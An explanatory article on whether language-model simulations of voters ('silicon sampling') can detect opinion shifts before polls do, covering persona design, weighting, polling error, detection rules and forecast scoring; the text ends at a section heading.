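# Can language model simulations forecast opinion shifts before polls detect them?

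## Simulated electorates and the claim made for them

A simulated electorate is a set of imagined voters whose survey answers come from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In this practice, which researchers also call silicon sampling, researchers and companies describe each voter to the model in a few lines of text and ask how that voter would answer a polling question. They then weight the answers so that the imagined voters resemble a real electorate in traits such as age, education and party. The result, like a poll's, is a percentage for each candidate or each side of an issue, but it takes minutes to produce where a survey takes days. Some sellers of these simulations say they can track opinion almost as it changes, which would let them detect shifts before any survey of real people could.

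### What a poll measures

A poll estimates how many people in a population hold a view by asking a small number of them, and this depends on choosing those few at random. *Polls Without People* (Recht, 2026) explains that the expected gap between the sample and the population shrinks with the square root of the sample size and hardly depends on the size of the population. For 600 respondents and an evenly divided public, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 600), or about four percentage points either way, and halving it would take 2,400 respondents.

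The formula assumes a random sample, but fewer people now agree to be part of one. Schneier, Berger and colleagues (2024) report in *Using AI for Political Polling* that 36% of the people telephoned by Pew Research Center, a large American survey organisation, would talk in 1997, but only 6% would by 2018. Pew now starts by picking US home addresses at random and writing to them by post, as its head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, explains in Pew Research Center's *Q&A*. This is slow and expensive. Pollsters must also weight the replies, since some groups answer more readily than others, and a pollster who weights badly can miss by a wide margin even with a random sample.

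### How a language model answers as a voter

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, write this as p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. For example, "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". To produce an answer, the program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

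Developers produce these probabilities by training the model on a very large body of text that ends at a date called the training cutoff. The model has no information about later events unless someone includes it in the instructions or lets the model search for it.

The same sensitivity to preceding text lets a model imitate different voters when it is given a description of each, called a persona. Argyle and colleagues at Brigham Young University wrote their personas in the first person. One begins, "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican." To obtain a vote, they ended the text with an unfinished sentence about whom the speaker had voted for in a given year, and recorded the probability the model gave each candidate's name. In *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023) instead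 asked the model for a letter to the editor, with a numerical score for the writer's position at the top. For a liberal, non-white man under 30 writing about background checks for young gun buyers, the model returned a score of 1, for support, and a letter that called the policy common sense. A persona together with the model's answers for it is called a synthetic respondent.

Turning thousands of these into one percentage takes a weighted average. If V is a vote for some candidate and b a type of voter, then

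P(V) = Σ P(V | b) × P(b),

where the model supplies the first term, how voters of each type vote, and a census or survey supplies the second, how common each type is. Suppose the model gives a candidate 70% among graduates and 45% among everyone else, and graduates make up 40% of the electorate. The estimate is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 45, or 55%. Statisticians call this step post-stratification, and pollsters use it too. It matters more here because the people who write on the internet, from whom the model learned, are not a cross-section of voters. Real applications use far finer types. The pipeline in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* drew 1,000 personas for each state from a table of 21 million population cells and took vote probabilities for each from OpenAI's GPT-6. (Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had an interest in the answer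 to its question.)

A synthetic respondent is closer to a guess about a type of voter than to a member of the public, so the margin-of-error formula for a poll of a thousand people does not apply to a thousand synthetic respondents. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a model that gave the same answer 200 times in a row when it had to pick one outcome per call, yet correctly put the split at 70 to 30 when asked to describe the whole distribution. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) modelled each of 14,000 synthetic respondents on an individual participant in the European Social Survey. With two different models, the synthetic answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer of people who shared the profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answer of the actual person. Adding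 personas reduces only the random part of the error. If the model is wrong about young men, every persona of a young man repeats the mistake, however many are added.

### Poll, estimate, forecast

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts, a distinction that helps clarify what simulations can be said to do. In the narrow sense, a poll records what certain people said on certain days. An estimate of current opinion covers the whole population, including people nobody asked. Recht considers the share of voters who would choose a candidate if the election were held today a much less solid quantity than a count of ballots, because nobody can ever count it. A forecast concerns something that has not happened yet, and an election forecast can eventually be checked against the vote count.

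A simulation can produce an estimate or a forecast but not a poll, though publishers have confused simulations with polls. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that most people trust their doctors and nurses, citing a figure from Aaru. New Statesman (2026) describes Aaru as a billion-dollar New York start-up that questions AI-generated personas. Axios later had to add a note identifying Aaru as a simulation firm, according to Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*.

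The main objection to simulated electorates is that they collect no new data. If some voters changed their minds last week for reasons that nobody has written down, the model and the personas stay the same, and so does the percentage they produce. The main hope is that simulations will be faster and cheaper than polls. Sanders and colleagues obtained 56,000 answers for about $18 and estimated that a human survey of similar size would cost at least a thousand times as much.

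### Where the idea came from

Attempts to simulate electorates are older than language models. In 1959 a company named Simulmatics fed 100,000 Gallup and Roper survey responses into a computer and sorted the electorate into 480 types, one of them "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female", according to The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction*. The historian Jill Lepore adds, in an article carried by History News Network, that the company grouped political issues into 52 clusters and built a simulation of the 1960 election, so that a campaign could ask how each type of voter would respond to a candidate's next move. How well it worked is still unclear. Simulmatics based every voter type on what people had told interviewers, whereas language models offered a way to fill in the answers from ordinary written text.

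Argyle and colleagues named the modern version and ran its first large test. They wrote a backstory describing each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, fill in that person's vote. They then averaged the results for the Republican candidate.

| Election | Survey participants | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% |
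| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% |

Argyle and colleagues regarded these gaps as fairly small, and in 2020 the simulated vote matched the participant's reported vote in 89% of cases. For forecasting shifts, though, the change between elections matters more, and the simulation got its direction wrong. Between 2016 and 2020 the Republican share among the participants fell by 6.5 points, while the simulated share rose by 4. The 2020 election was also the only one of the three held after GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. The comparison is imperfect because the 2020 backstories lacked the voter's state and feelings about the flag. Still, each backstory included the party and ideology that the participant had just reported to an interviewer, so the simulation relied on fresh survey data. Among pure independents, who have no party from which to predict their vote, agreement in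 2020 was 53%, little better than chance.

Sanders and colleagues showed the effect of the training cutoff more clearly. They put seven questions to GPT-3.5, whose training text ended in September 2021, and compared its answers with a large survey from autumn 2022. The simulated and real averages for each ideological group correlated at 98% on a total abortion ban and 97% on approval of the Supreme Court. The simulation was much less accurate on American involvement in the war in Ukraine, where Russia's full-scale invasion began five months after the training text ended. Real respondents supported involvement almost uniformly, with little sign of an ideological divide. Simulated respondents were much less supportive, and the "very liberal" ones were firmly opposed, much as one might have predicted from the arguments over Iraq.

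As a remedy, Schneier and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that study, proposed in 2024 that each simulated voter look up the news before answering, using the outlets and social media that people in the same demographic group would see. They did not expect great precision, but they thought imperfect signals were good enough to track the direction of change over time, and that a system could turn to human respondents when its estimates were uncertain. However, the simulation got the direction wrong on Ukraine, so the proposal depends on whether access to news corrects that error.

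By then companies were already selling something similar. *No people, no problem* (Albergotti, 2024) described the service sold by one of them, Aaru, based on interviews with its founders. Aaru used census data to replicate a district's voters, gave each simulated voter hundreds of traits, and had them gather information online to imitate real people's media diets. A typical run used about 5,000 of these voters, took 30 to 90 seconds, and cost the client less than a tenth as much as a human survey. One founder, Cameron Fink, said the company could in theory watch the effect of every tweet. He also predicted that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election, though pollsters were still working during the 2026 midterms.

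University researchers have since built their own version. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave their personas biographies, memories of major events and, for some, current news, and applied them to the 2026 House elections. These additions moved the estimate towards the Democrats, the direction the polls suggested, but produced a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

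### Three versions of the claim

The claim that simulations can detect shifts in opinion before polls do may mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The least demanding claim is that a simulation forecasts the result of a vote better than the polls do. The lack of new data is not a serious problem for this claim. As Recht says of election prediction, there is nothing wrong with modelling, and nobody has to talk to voters to do it. The claim can be tested by recording a dated forecast before the vote and comparing it with the polling average from the same date. The test needs more than one election night because errors in neighbouring races tend to be correlated. In the 14 Senate races that Verasight examined in 2026, both the simulation and the polls leaned too Republican on average, so the 14 results provide rather less evidence than 14 independent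 trials would. Beating the polls also wouldn't prove that the simulation had detected a shift in opinion. If the polls were three points too low for one party all year, a model that had the level right and never changed its forecast would beat them.

A simulation that reads the news might estimate an event's effect on opinion within the hour, before pollsters have had time to ask about it. Aaru reported in 2024 that when a gunman shot Donald Trump, a large share of its simulated voters switched to him at once, and many switched back over the following hours as details about the attacker emerged. No survey could show whether real voters did the same, because interviewing takes longer than the whole episode lasted. To support such a claim, a company would have to publish its estimate before the first post-event interviews began, then compare it with polls that used the same method before and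 after the event. It would have to do this for every event on a list drawn up by a fixed rule, including the many that change nobody's mind. A simulation that shifts with every headline will sometimes be right, so the test has to penalize spurious change, meaning movement in the simulated figures when no real voters have changed their minds. The simulation also has to be more accurate than a guess that nothing has changed. The model can get the facts of the event from the news, but it is still unclear whether past text contains enough information about how people react.

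Forecasting a shift whose cause has not yet occurred is harder still, because someone must predict the scandal, recession or ceasefire as well as the response to it, and a model of voters covers only the response. Sellers usually avoid this difficulty by making conditional forecasts, such as "if the candidate gives this speech, support will rise by two points." Simulmatics worked that way, and Albergotti suggests that any politician could now poll a speech before giving it. Such a forecast is useful if true, but it can be checked against voters only if the candidate gives the speech, and candidates tend to drop speeches that simulate badly. One correct unconditional forecast would prove little, since among enough forecasters someone will have predicted almost any outcome. Supporting an unconditional claim would require a long series of dated forecasts, each stating the direction, size and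 deadline of a shift and its probability, with the failures published alongside the successes.

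## Fixing what counts as a shift and when polls detect it

Polls rise and fall from week to week partly by chance, so someone who forecasts a rise can usually find a poll that shows one. To test whether a simulation was early, researchers therefore have to write down beforehand exactly what will count as a shift in the polls. The detection date is the first day on which published polls meet that rule, and the lead time is the number of days between a correct, dated forecast and the detection date. Requiring more evidence from the polls makes the detection date later, which lengthens the lead time that a seller of simulations can advertise.

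### How large a change has to be

Election forecasts usually concern the margin, which is the leading side's share minus the other side's. Sampling error affects the margin more than either share, because a sample with too many supporters of one candidate generally has too few of the other. Franklin (2002), in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*, gives the formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the two candidates' shares among n respondents, the variance of the margin is approximately

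Var(p₁ − p₂) = [(p₁ + p₂) − (p₁ − p₂)²] / n.

If 1,000 people split evenly and nobody is undecided, the variance of the margin is 1/1,000. The standard error is the square root of that, about 3.2 percentage points. When two polls draw their samples independently, their variances add, so the standard error of the change in the margin is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 4.5 points. A change must exceed 1.96 times that, about 8.8 points, to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

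Few campaign events move opinion that far. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the example of a lead that grows from five points in one poll to eight in the next. Those results are consistent with anything from a five-point fall in the lead to an eleven-point rise, and Pew warns that two polls alone are almost never enough to measure a change in a race.

Averaging ten such polls before the event and ten after it divides the standard error by only √10, which lowers the smallest clear change to about 2.8 points. A real shift of exactly that size would still pass the test only half the time, since chance lowers the estimate as often as it raises it. For an 80% probability of detection, the real shift has to be about four points. Brookings' *Biden's debate performance threatens his ability to win* (2024) puts the average effect of first presidential debates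 since 1976 at 2.4 points over the following two weeks. If that figure refers to the margin, a change of that size would need fourteen polls on each side to count as clear.

Repeated checking creates the opposite problem, which is false detections. At the 95% level, a comparison between two periods will give a false detection one time in twenty when opinion hasn't changed. Twelve independent comparisons of this kind in a year give a 46% chance of at least one false detection. A rule applied every day therefore needs a higher threshold than one applied once.

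### Weighting, pollsters and shared errors

The 2.8-point figure assumes simple random samples. Pollsters weight their respondents, which increases the variance of their estimates by a factor called the design effect. CNN (2024) polled 565 debate watchers on the night Joe Biden debated Donald Trump. The simple formula gives a margin of error of 4.1 points, but CNN reported 5.5 because the design effect was 1.75. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues calculate that the standard errors of some leading polls should be 30% larger for this reason, and note that pollsters often omit the correction. A 30% increase raises the 8.8 points to 11.4 and the 2.8 to 3.6.

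Pollsters also differ in how they word questions and decide who is likely to vote. *What the polls say after the first presidential debate* (Skelley, 2024) collected the early results from that summer. Leger went from Biden ahead by two to Trump ahead by seven, Morning Consult moved by one point, and CNN's pollster found the same six-point Trump lead as in April. An average can therefore move just because different firms published that week. Comparing each firm with its own previous poll removes any constant difference between firms, but leaves fewer polls to use.

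Polls of the same race share some errors, which averaging the polls does not remove. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level campaigns between 1998 and 2014 with the results. The root-mean-square error (RMSE), a typical size of miss that weights large misses more heavily, was 3.5 points on a candidate's share of the two-party vote, or seven points on the margin between the candidates. This was about twice what the stated margins of error implied. Intervals that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so for only 73% of Senate polls, partly because of a shared error that averaged about two points. A later analysis, *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022), concluded that earlier estimates of this shared error were too extreme, by 10% for presidential races and 25% for Senate races.

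This does less harm when detecting shifts because, as Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out, a constant error cancels out when one poll is subtracted from another. If polls are three points too Republican in both May and June, the difference between them still measures the change correctly.

But shared errors can change over time. In *Total Recall Bias*, Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting examined polls from the autumn of 2026, when many pollsters weighted their samples by how people said they had voted in 2024. Some disaffected Trump voters no longer admitted to having voted for him, so weighting the remaining self-declared Trump voters up to his actual 2024 share overrepresented his supporters. They estimate that this distorted polls of the national House vote by about two points, or one on a more cautious estimate. The error grows as more voters stop admitting they voted for Trump, so polls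 would miss part of a real move away from the president's party.

### When the swing is in who answers

In mid-September 2012, Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about four points in the polls. After their first debate, on October 3, Romney led by slightly over one point. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) attributes most of this swing to differential nonresponse, meaning that one side's supporters became less willing than the other's to answer surveys. Commentators had interpreted the swing as voters changing their minds.

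In Pew's polls, Obama led 51 to 42 in September and was tied at 46 just after the debate. Over the same weeks, the share of respondents who remembered voting for Obama in 2008 fell from 47% to 42%, while the share who remembered voting for his opponent, John McCain, rose from 32% to 37%. Since nobody's 2008 vote had changed, either some people now remembered theirs differently or different people were answering. We can't tell which from two separate samples.

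To find out, Gelman and colleagues followed the same people through a daily survey on the Xbox games console. Respondents gave their party, ideology and 2008 vote the first time they took part. The analysis covers 83,283 people who first answered before the debate and gave about four interviews each. Since 93% of the panel were men and two-thirds were under 30, the raw figures were a poor guide to the electorate. The researchers therefore post-stratified the answers to match the 2008 electorate, using 6,528 types of voter defined by sex, race, age, education and state.

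With these weights, which resemble those of an ordinary media poll, Obama's share fell by six points in the four days after the debate. The researchers then added party, ideology and 2008 vote to the weighting, using answers people gave before the debate, which reduced the fall to between two and three points. Among the 12,425 people who answered in both the week before and the week after, the researchers estimated that only 0.5% switched from Obama to Romney and 0.2% switched from Romney to Obama.

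A panel run by the RAND Corporation, which paid its members and got answers from about 80% of them, also showed a much smaller swing than Pew's. More than half of the apparent movement was spurious, though "mythical" may be slightly too strong a word, because a fall of two to three points in Obama's share changes the margin by four to six points.

*Don't believe the bounce* (2016) reports similar swings that year, when Trump's supporters answered surveys more readily after the Republican convention and Democrats did so after their own. In 2024 CHIP50, a university survey project, re-interviewed more than 1,200 people after the Biden–Trump debate. Matthew Baum, one of the project's researchers, told Harvard Kennedy School that 94% of Biden's earlier supporters and 86% of Trump's had kept their choice, and CHIP50's *No Change* (2024) found no substantial shift in the race. Two weeks after the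 debate, Trump's lead had grown by less than 2.8 points in each of two polling averages, from 1.5 to 3.3 points in one and from 0.4 to 1.3 in the other, according to NewsNation's *5 things we now know about Biden and Trump*.

Suppose a simulation had processed coverage of the 2012 debate that same night and moved six points towards Romney. Polls would have shown a similar shift within a week, and a careless evaluator would have credited the simulation with forecasting it several days early. But the simulation would have been wrong about the voters. At best, it would have forecast which party's supporters were more willing to answer polls. Such accidental success is quite likely, because a model trained on years of news has processed many stories in which a candidate's poll numbers fall after a bad debate.

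The swing could still have some meaning if people who stop answering surveys also stay home on election day, but Gelman and colleagues consider this speculative. By the third debate, on October 22, Democrats were answering surveys as much as before, and their share of presidential voters had barely varied since 1984. Their return suggests requiring a shift to last for, say, four weeks before counting it, though this would also reject real changes of opinion that fade quickly. Where the data exist, a better safeguard is to check the shift against a panel that re-interviews the same people.

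### From event to detection date

A simulation has from the event until enough polls have appeared to detect a shift. In September 2022 that period was very short. On Friday the 23rd, the British finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced a "mini-budget" that proved deeply unpopular. The polling company YouGov was already interviewing, and its figures moved as follows.

| Fieldwork, 2022 | Conservative | Labour | Labour lead |
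|---|---|---|---|
| September 21–23 | 32% | 40% | 8 |
| September 23–25 | 28% | 45% | 17 |
| September 28–29 | 21% | 54% | 33 |

The first two rows come from YouGov's *Voting Intention* (2022) and the last from its *Labour open up 33-point vote intention lead in wake of mini-Budget chaos*. For the final poll, YouGov (2022) questioned 1,712 adults, about two-thirds of whom named a party. If the earlier polls were of similar size, a change in the lead had to exceed roughly seven points to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

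The nine-point rise in the poll published on Monday the 26th already counts as a shift. If one poll is enough, the detection date is the 26th, and a forecast published on the evening of the announcement would have had a lead time of three days. If a second poll must confirm the first, the detection date is Thursday the 29th, when *Labour surges to 33-point lead over Tories after Liz Truss budget 'disaster'* (Stone, 2022) reported the new figures. The same forecast would then have had a lead time of six days. The direction of the shift was easy to guess that weekend, so a forecaster would have earned more credit for predicting its size.

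This swing was probably real. YouGov weights by past vote, so a shortage of former Conservatives could not have produced it. The proportion of former Conservatives who had moved to Labour rose from 8% to 17% in three days, and YouGov reported that the mix of party supporters entering the sample was normal. YouGov had a commercial interest in defending a startling poll, but these are the right checks. The mini-budget's contribution to the shift is harder to determine because Labour was holding its annual conference the same week.

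Slower shifts leave more time to forecast them, but also more room to argue about whether they have happened. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Suppose a shift had been defined as a fall of 2.8 points in Trump's net approval (approval minus disapproval) from its level on the eve of the war. In the RealClearPolitics average, that level was −12.2. *Has Operation Epic Fury Affected Trump's Approval Rating?* (Bevan, 2026) found it slightly better on March 9, at −11.0. Two weeks later, *Trump Approval Falls to Term Low as Iran War Drags On* (Draeger, 2026) put it at −14.4, the lowest of his second term but still only 2.2 points below the pre-war level. In Nate Silver's average, net approval fell from about −12 to −17 during March, well past the threshold, according to Wake Up To Politics' *The Iran War Has Been a Political Disaster*. *Trump is losing the public over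 Iran* (2026) reports that in the average published by 50+1, a polling website, it had fallen only from −19 to −21 by April 7.

Individual pollsters also disagreed. Reuters/Ipsos found that Trump's approval fell from 40% to 36% in late March, according to L'Orient Today's *Trump's approval hits new 36 percent low as fuel prices surge* (2026). AP-NORC's *Trump's overall approval rating is steady* (2026) reports 36% in early February and 37% in June. Someone who could choose the poll series afterwards could date the shift to March or deny that it happened.

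A simulation might still have been useful here, because there was time to forecast a delayed reaction. Bevan noted on March 9 that petrol had already risen by nearly a dollar a gallon in some areas while approval had not moved. But a correct forecast of decline would not have shown much understanding of the war, since simply extending the existing trend would have given the right direction. According to *War with No Rally* (2026), the New York Times tracker had already slipped from 50% at Trump's inauguration to 41% just before the attack.

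### Scores and the no-change baseline

For forecasts of a number, such as next month's margin, the usual score is the RMSE:

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (forecast − outcome)²].

A simulation's score means little without a simple baseline for comparison. The natural choice is the no-change baseline, the forecast that next month's polling average will equal today's. It is hard to beat because opinion usually changes little.

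Suppose the margin changes by 0, +1, −1 and +4 points over four months. The no-change baseline misses by those amounts, so its RMSE is 2.1. A simulation that forecasts changes of +3, −2, +2 and +5 has an RMSE of 2.6. It came within a point of the only large shift but was the worse forecast overall, because it missed by 3 points in each of the other months, forecasting movement that didn't happen.

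Other forecasts give the probability of an event, such as the margin moving by at least three points within 30 days. Their Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is a poor standard to beat when shifts are rare. In a hypothetical set of 100 monthly forecasts across many races, ten contain real shifts. A simulation gives an 80% probability of a shift in 40 of the forecasts and 5% in the rest. It catches eight of the ten shifts, but 32 of its 40 alarms are false, and its Brier score is 0.23. A constant forecast of 10%, based only on how often shifts happen, would score 0.09, even though the simulation would look better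 to an evaluator who counted only hits.

### Testing for added information

A simulation can lose to the no-change baseline and still contain something useful, for instance if it exaggerates every movement but has the direction right. A regression can detect this. Let P(t) be the margin in the polling average on day t, S(t) the margin in the simulation that day, and h the forecast period, say 30 days. Researchers fit

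P(t+h) − P(t) = a + b[S(t) − P(t)] + c[P(t) − P(t−h)] + error.

The left side of the equation is how far the polls moved after the forecast. The coefficient b measures how much of the gap between the simulation and the polls closed as the polls later moved. If b is 0.3 and the simulation is four points more Democratic than the polls, the expected poll movement is 1.2 points towards the Democrats, other things equal. If b is zero, the gap does not help predict how the polls will move.

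The constant a accounts for any steady difference in level, so a simulation could still pass if it ran ten points too Democratic all year, which is the size of the gap Jonaitis and colleagues found for the House elections. The term with c controls for the recent trend. Polling averages mix old polls with new ones, so they keep moving for a while after opinion has stopped changing. Without this term, a simulation that merely repeated the latest poll headlines would get credit for predicting that movement.

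P(t) appears on both sides of the equation, which makes b positive even for a simulation that returns the same number every day. If the polls are too Democratic on day t by chance, they will probably fall back later, and the simulation will probably be below them that day. Researchers can reduce this problem by splitting the polls at random into two halves, using one half to measure the gap and recent trend and the other to measure the later movement. They should also run the regression with a constant in place of S(t) and check whether the simulation predicts better than the constant.

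The data must come from after the developers finished building and adjusting the simulation, since they could tune it to fit past polls. Researchers can then estimate the coefficients on some months and predict the polls in later months, once with the simulation's term and once without it. If including the term does not lower the RMSE, the simulation has added nothing to what the polls already contain. The test also takes a long time, because a year's 365 daily forecasts cover only about twelve separate 30-day periods, and races in the same country tend to move together.

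### What to fix in advance

Before the first forecast, the people running the test should publish:

- The quantity and population, such as the Democratic margin among registered voters in polls of the House vote. "Momentum" or "enthusiasm" will not do.
- The polling average by name, or the list of pollsters, with a plan for what happens if one of them stops publishing.
- The detection rule: how many polls, how large a change, how long it must last, and what check will rule out a swing in who answers.
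- The rule for choosing events, such as every televised debate and every resignation from the cabinet, and the quiet periods in which to count false alarms.
- The exact version of the simulation, including the model, personas and instructions, and which run counts if there are several.
- The form of each forecast: direction, size, deadline and probability, with a public timestamp.
- The scores, the baselines and the number of forecasts after which the test ends. A seller who can stop whenever the record looks good will eventually have a good record.

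## Building a simulated electorate and checking it against real surveys

Running such a test first requires building a simulated electorate, which means deciding which people to imagine, what to tell the model about them, how to ask for their answers and which of them will vote. Any of these decisions can change the result by more than a typical campaign event does. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) describe the process in detail in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* They tried to make their system, codenamed THESEUS, as strong as they could. They published the paper through Verasight, a survey company that benefits if simulations do badly.

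### Choosing the people

A simulated electorate starts from a population table, which lists types of people and how common each type is. Builders often use census microdata, the anonymous records of individual people, because these records show how traits combine. For example, they show how many graduates over 60 live on low incomes, while a published summary might give only the number of graduates and the number of over-60s. THESEUS drew 1,000 adult citizens from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large official survey, and added the income, racial mix and 2020 presidential vote of each person's local area.

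The census, however, doesn't ask about politics. A political survey supplies party and past vote, but it costs money and includes only people who answer surveys. A voter file, the list of registered voters, records who turned out at past elections but omits people who have never registered. Builders can also generate plausible individuals from published totals. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, used more than 330,000 such people, whom a statistical program had reconstructed from census and commercial data. The simulated people's combinations of traits are only as realistic as the program's assumptions.

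The builder can then simulate every type in the table or draw a random sample. A sample is cheaper, and its size matters surprisingly little. When Morris and colleagues went from 500 personas to 5,000, the average error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7. (Average error here means the typical gap, in percentage points, between the simulated and real share choosing each answer.)

### Deciding what each persona contains

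Building a persona from demographics alone requires no survey data, but many people of the same age, race and education vote differently. Party, ideology and past vote are far more informative. According to Morris and colleagues, they account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and in the "generic ballot", the question of which party's candidate someone would support for Congress.

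To add these traits to people from the census, THESEUS used regression models that Morris and colleagues fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews from May 2025 to March 2026. The models predicted party, ideology, 2024 vote, personal finances and news habits from demographics and location. One resulting persona is a Black man aged 45 to 64 in South Carolina, with a high-school education and an income under $25,000. He is a very liberal independent who did not vote in 2024 and follows the news on television.

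Even this simulation began with thousands of interviews, which the researchers estimate would cost $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's panel. The interviews also go out of date, so some personas still belong to a party that real voters have since left.

A builder can go further and model real individuals. Toubia (2025) contrasts generic demographic personas with "digital twins", which combine a language model with rich information about one person. In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the model the transcripts. The review *AI-generated survey data* puts the twins' accuracy at 0.85, where 1 means matching people's answers as well as the people themselves did when asked again. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a newer study which found that digital twins do not yet replicate the views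 of the people they imitate. A simulated electorate needs accurate averages more than accurate individuals, so this finding does not rule out using twins, but it weakens the case for paying for long interviews.

Adding information can also make the averages worse. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025), the researchers wrote a persona for each of 1,500 people Verasight had interviewed, starting with demographics, party and ideology. They then asked the model to reason step by step, added each person's turnout record from a voter file, switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and finally added the person's real opinion of Donald Trump's tariffs.

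The best version came within one point on the generic ballot but was the least accurate of the four on Trump's approval. On whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or offer them a path to legal status, the error was 11.3 points even with all the added information. The extra facts would have helped an ordinary regression, which learns from survey data how much weight to give each fact. A language model has learned its associations from other text, so it may not weigh a person's view of tariffs the way voters do.

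### Asking for an answer or for probabilities

The simplest instruction tells the model to pick one of the listed answers. If it always picks the most likely one, the results are distorted. Suppose 55% of men and 45% of women support a candidate, and the model estimates both figures correctly. Every simulated man will then support the candidate and every simulated woman will oppose them, which widens the gap between men and women from 10 points to 100.

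Asking for probabilities avoids this. The builder can read them from the model's token probabilities, as Argyle and colleagues did with GPT-3, or have the model write them out. THESEUS had GPT-5.4 write out a probability for every answer to 16 questions. For example, a persona might be 65% likely to approve of Trump, 30% likely to disapprove and 5% likely to be unsure. Written probabilities need checking too, since a model can produce a plausible number without any evidence for it.

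In THESEUS, asking the model to reason through each persona's party, ideology and other traits before answering reduced the average error from roughly 8.0 points to 6.7. The instructions also said that "don't know" should make up 2–5% of answers on presidential approval and 18–35% on obscure policy questions, because that answer had almost never appeared in earlier simulations. This correction is sensible, but it comes from the researchers' knowledge of surveys, so matching those percentages doesn't show that the model can predict them.

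A more thorough remedy is fine-tuning, which here means training an existing model further on real survey results until its probabilities resemble them. Suh and colleagues (2025) did this with 3,362 questions from established opinion surveys and the answers of many population subgroups, reducing the gap between model and human answers by up to 46%. The improvement carried over to surveys not used in training. Morris and colleagues object that fine-tuning a model for questions about new events would require new surveys, which defeats the purpose. This objection is strong if people react to each event in a new way, but weaker if their reactions repeat patterns found in old surveys.

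### Turnout and weighting: a worked example

A vote forecast also needs a turnout model, because many people with opinions don't vote. The builder can ask each persona how likely it is to vote, but people overstate their likelihood of voting in surveys, and THESEUS missed even the overstated figures by 4.3 points. The builder can instead use past turnout from a voter file, which records what people did but can't show that someone has recently lost interest. Yu and colleagues simply counted every persona who preferred one of the two main parties.

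It is usually better to give each persona a probability of voting than to divide people into voters and non-voters, because a strict cut-off discards everyone just below it. If Nᵍ is a group's share of the adult population, tᵍ its turnout and sᵍ its support for a candidate, the candidate's vote share is

Σ Nᵍtᵍsᵍ / Σ Nᵍtᵍ.

The following figures are invented, and everyone who votes chooses either candidate A or candidate B.

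| Age group | Share of adults | Turnout | Votes per 100 adults | Support for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 35% | 40% | 14 | 60% |
| 40 to 64 | 40% | 60% | 24 | 50% |
| 65 and over | 25% | 72% | 18 | 40% |

Among all adults, A leads with 0.35 × 60 + 0.40 × 50 + 0.25 × 40, or 51%. Among voters, A receives 8.4 + 12 + 7.2 = 27.6 of the 56 votes, or 49.3%, and loses. If turnout among the under-40s rose from 40% to 55%, A would receive 30.75 of 61.25 votes, or 50.2%, and win. The margin would move by 1.8 points without anyone changing their mind about the candidates.

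With many traits, the table of groups becomes too large to fill reliably, so builders often use raking. This method adjusts the personas' weights for one trait at a time and repeats until every total matches its target. THESEUS matched census totals for demographics and Verasight's survey totals for political attitudes, including the combination of race and party.

### Calibrating to known totals

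The last step compares the simulation with a total that the builder already knows and corrects the difference. Suppose the example above describes the previous election, and A actually won 52%. Adding 2.7 points to every group would be crude, since a group already at 99% would end up above 100%. A logit shift adds the same amount, δ, to each group's log-odds instead:

log[s′ᵍ / (1 − s′ᵍ)] = log[sᵍ / (1 − sᵍ)] + δ.

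Here δ is about 0.11. Support for A rises to 62.6%, 52.8% and 42.7% in the three age groups, and total support becomes 52%. The builder can reuse this δ for the next election, assuming the model will make the same error again.

The data used to calibrate a simulation matter a great deal for early detection. A correction fitted to the last election and then kept fixed leaves later movement in the simulation almost unchanged. But a simulation recalibrated to the polls every week will follow them, which makes any claim that it moves ahead of them hard to believe. One version of THESEUS moved its answers halfway towards a national estimate that a language model produced after researching each question. This helped most on difficult questions about recent events, but if the research turned up published polls, part of the gain came from those polls.

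### What political context and inferred ideology changed

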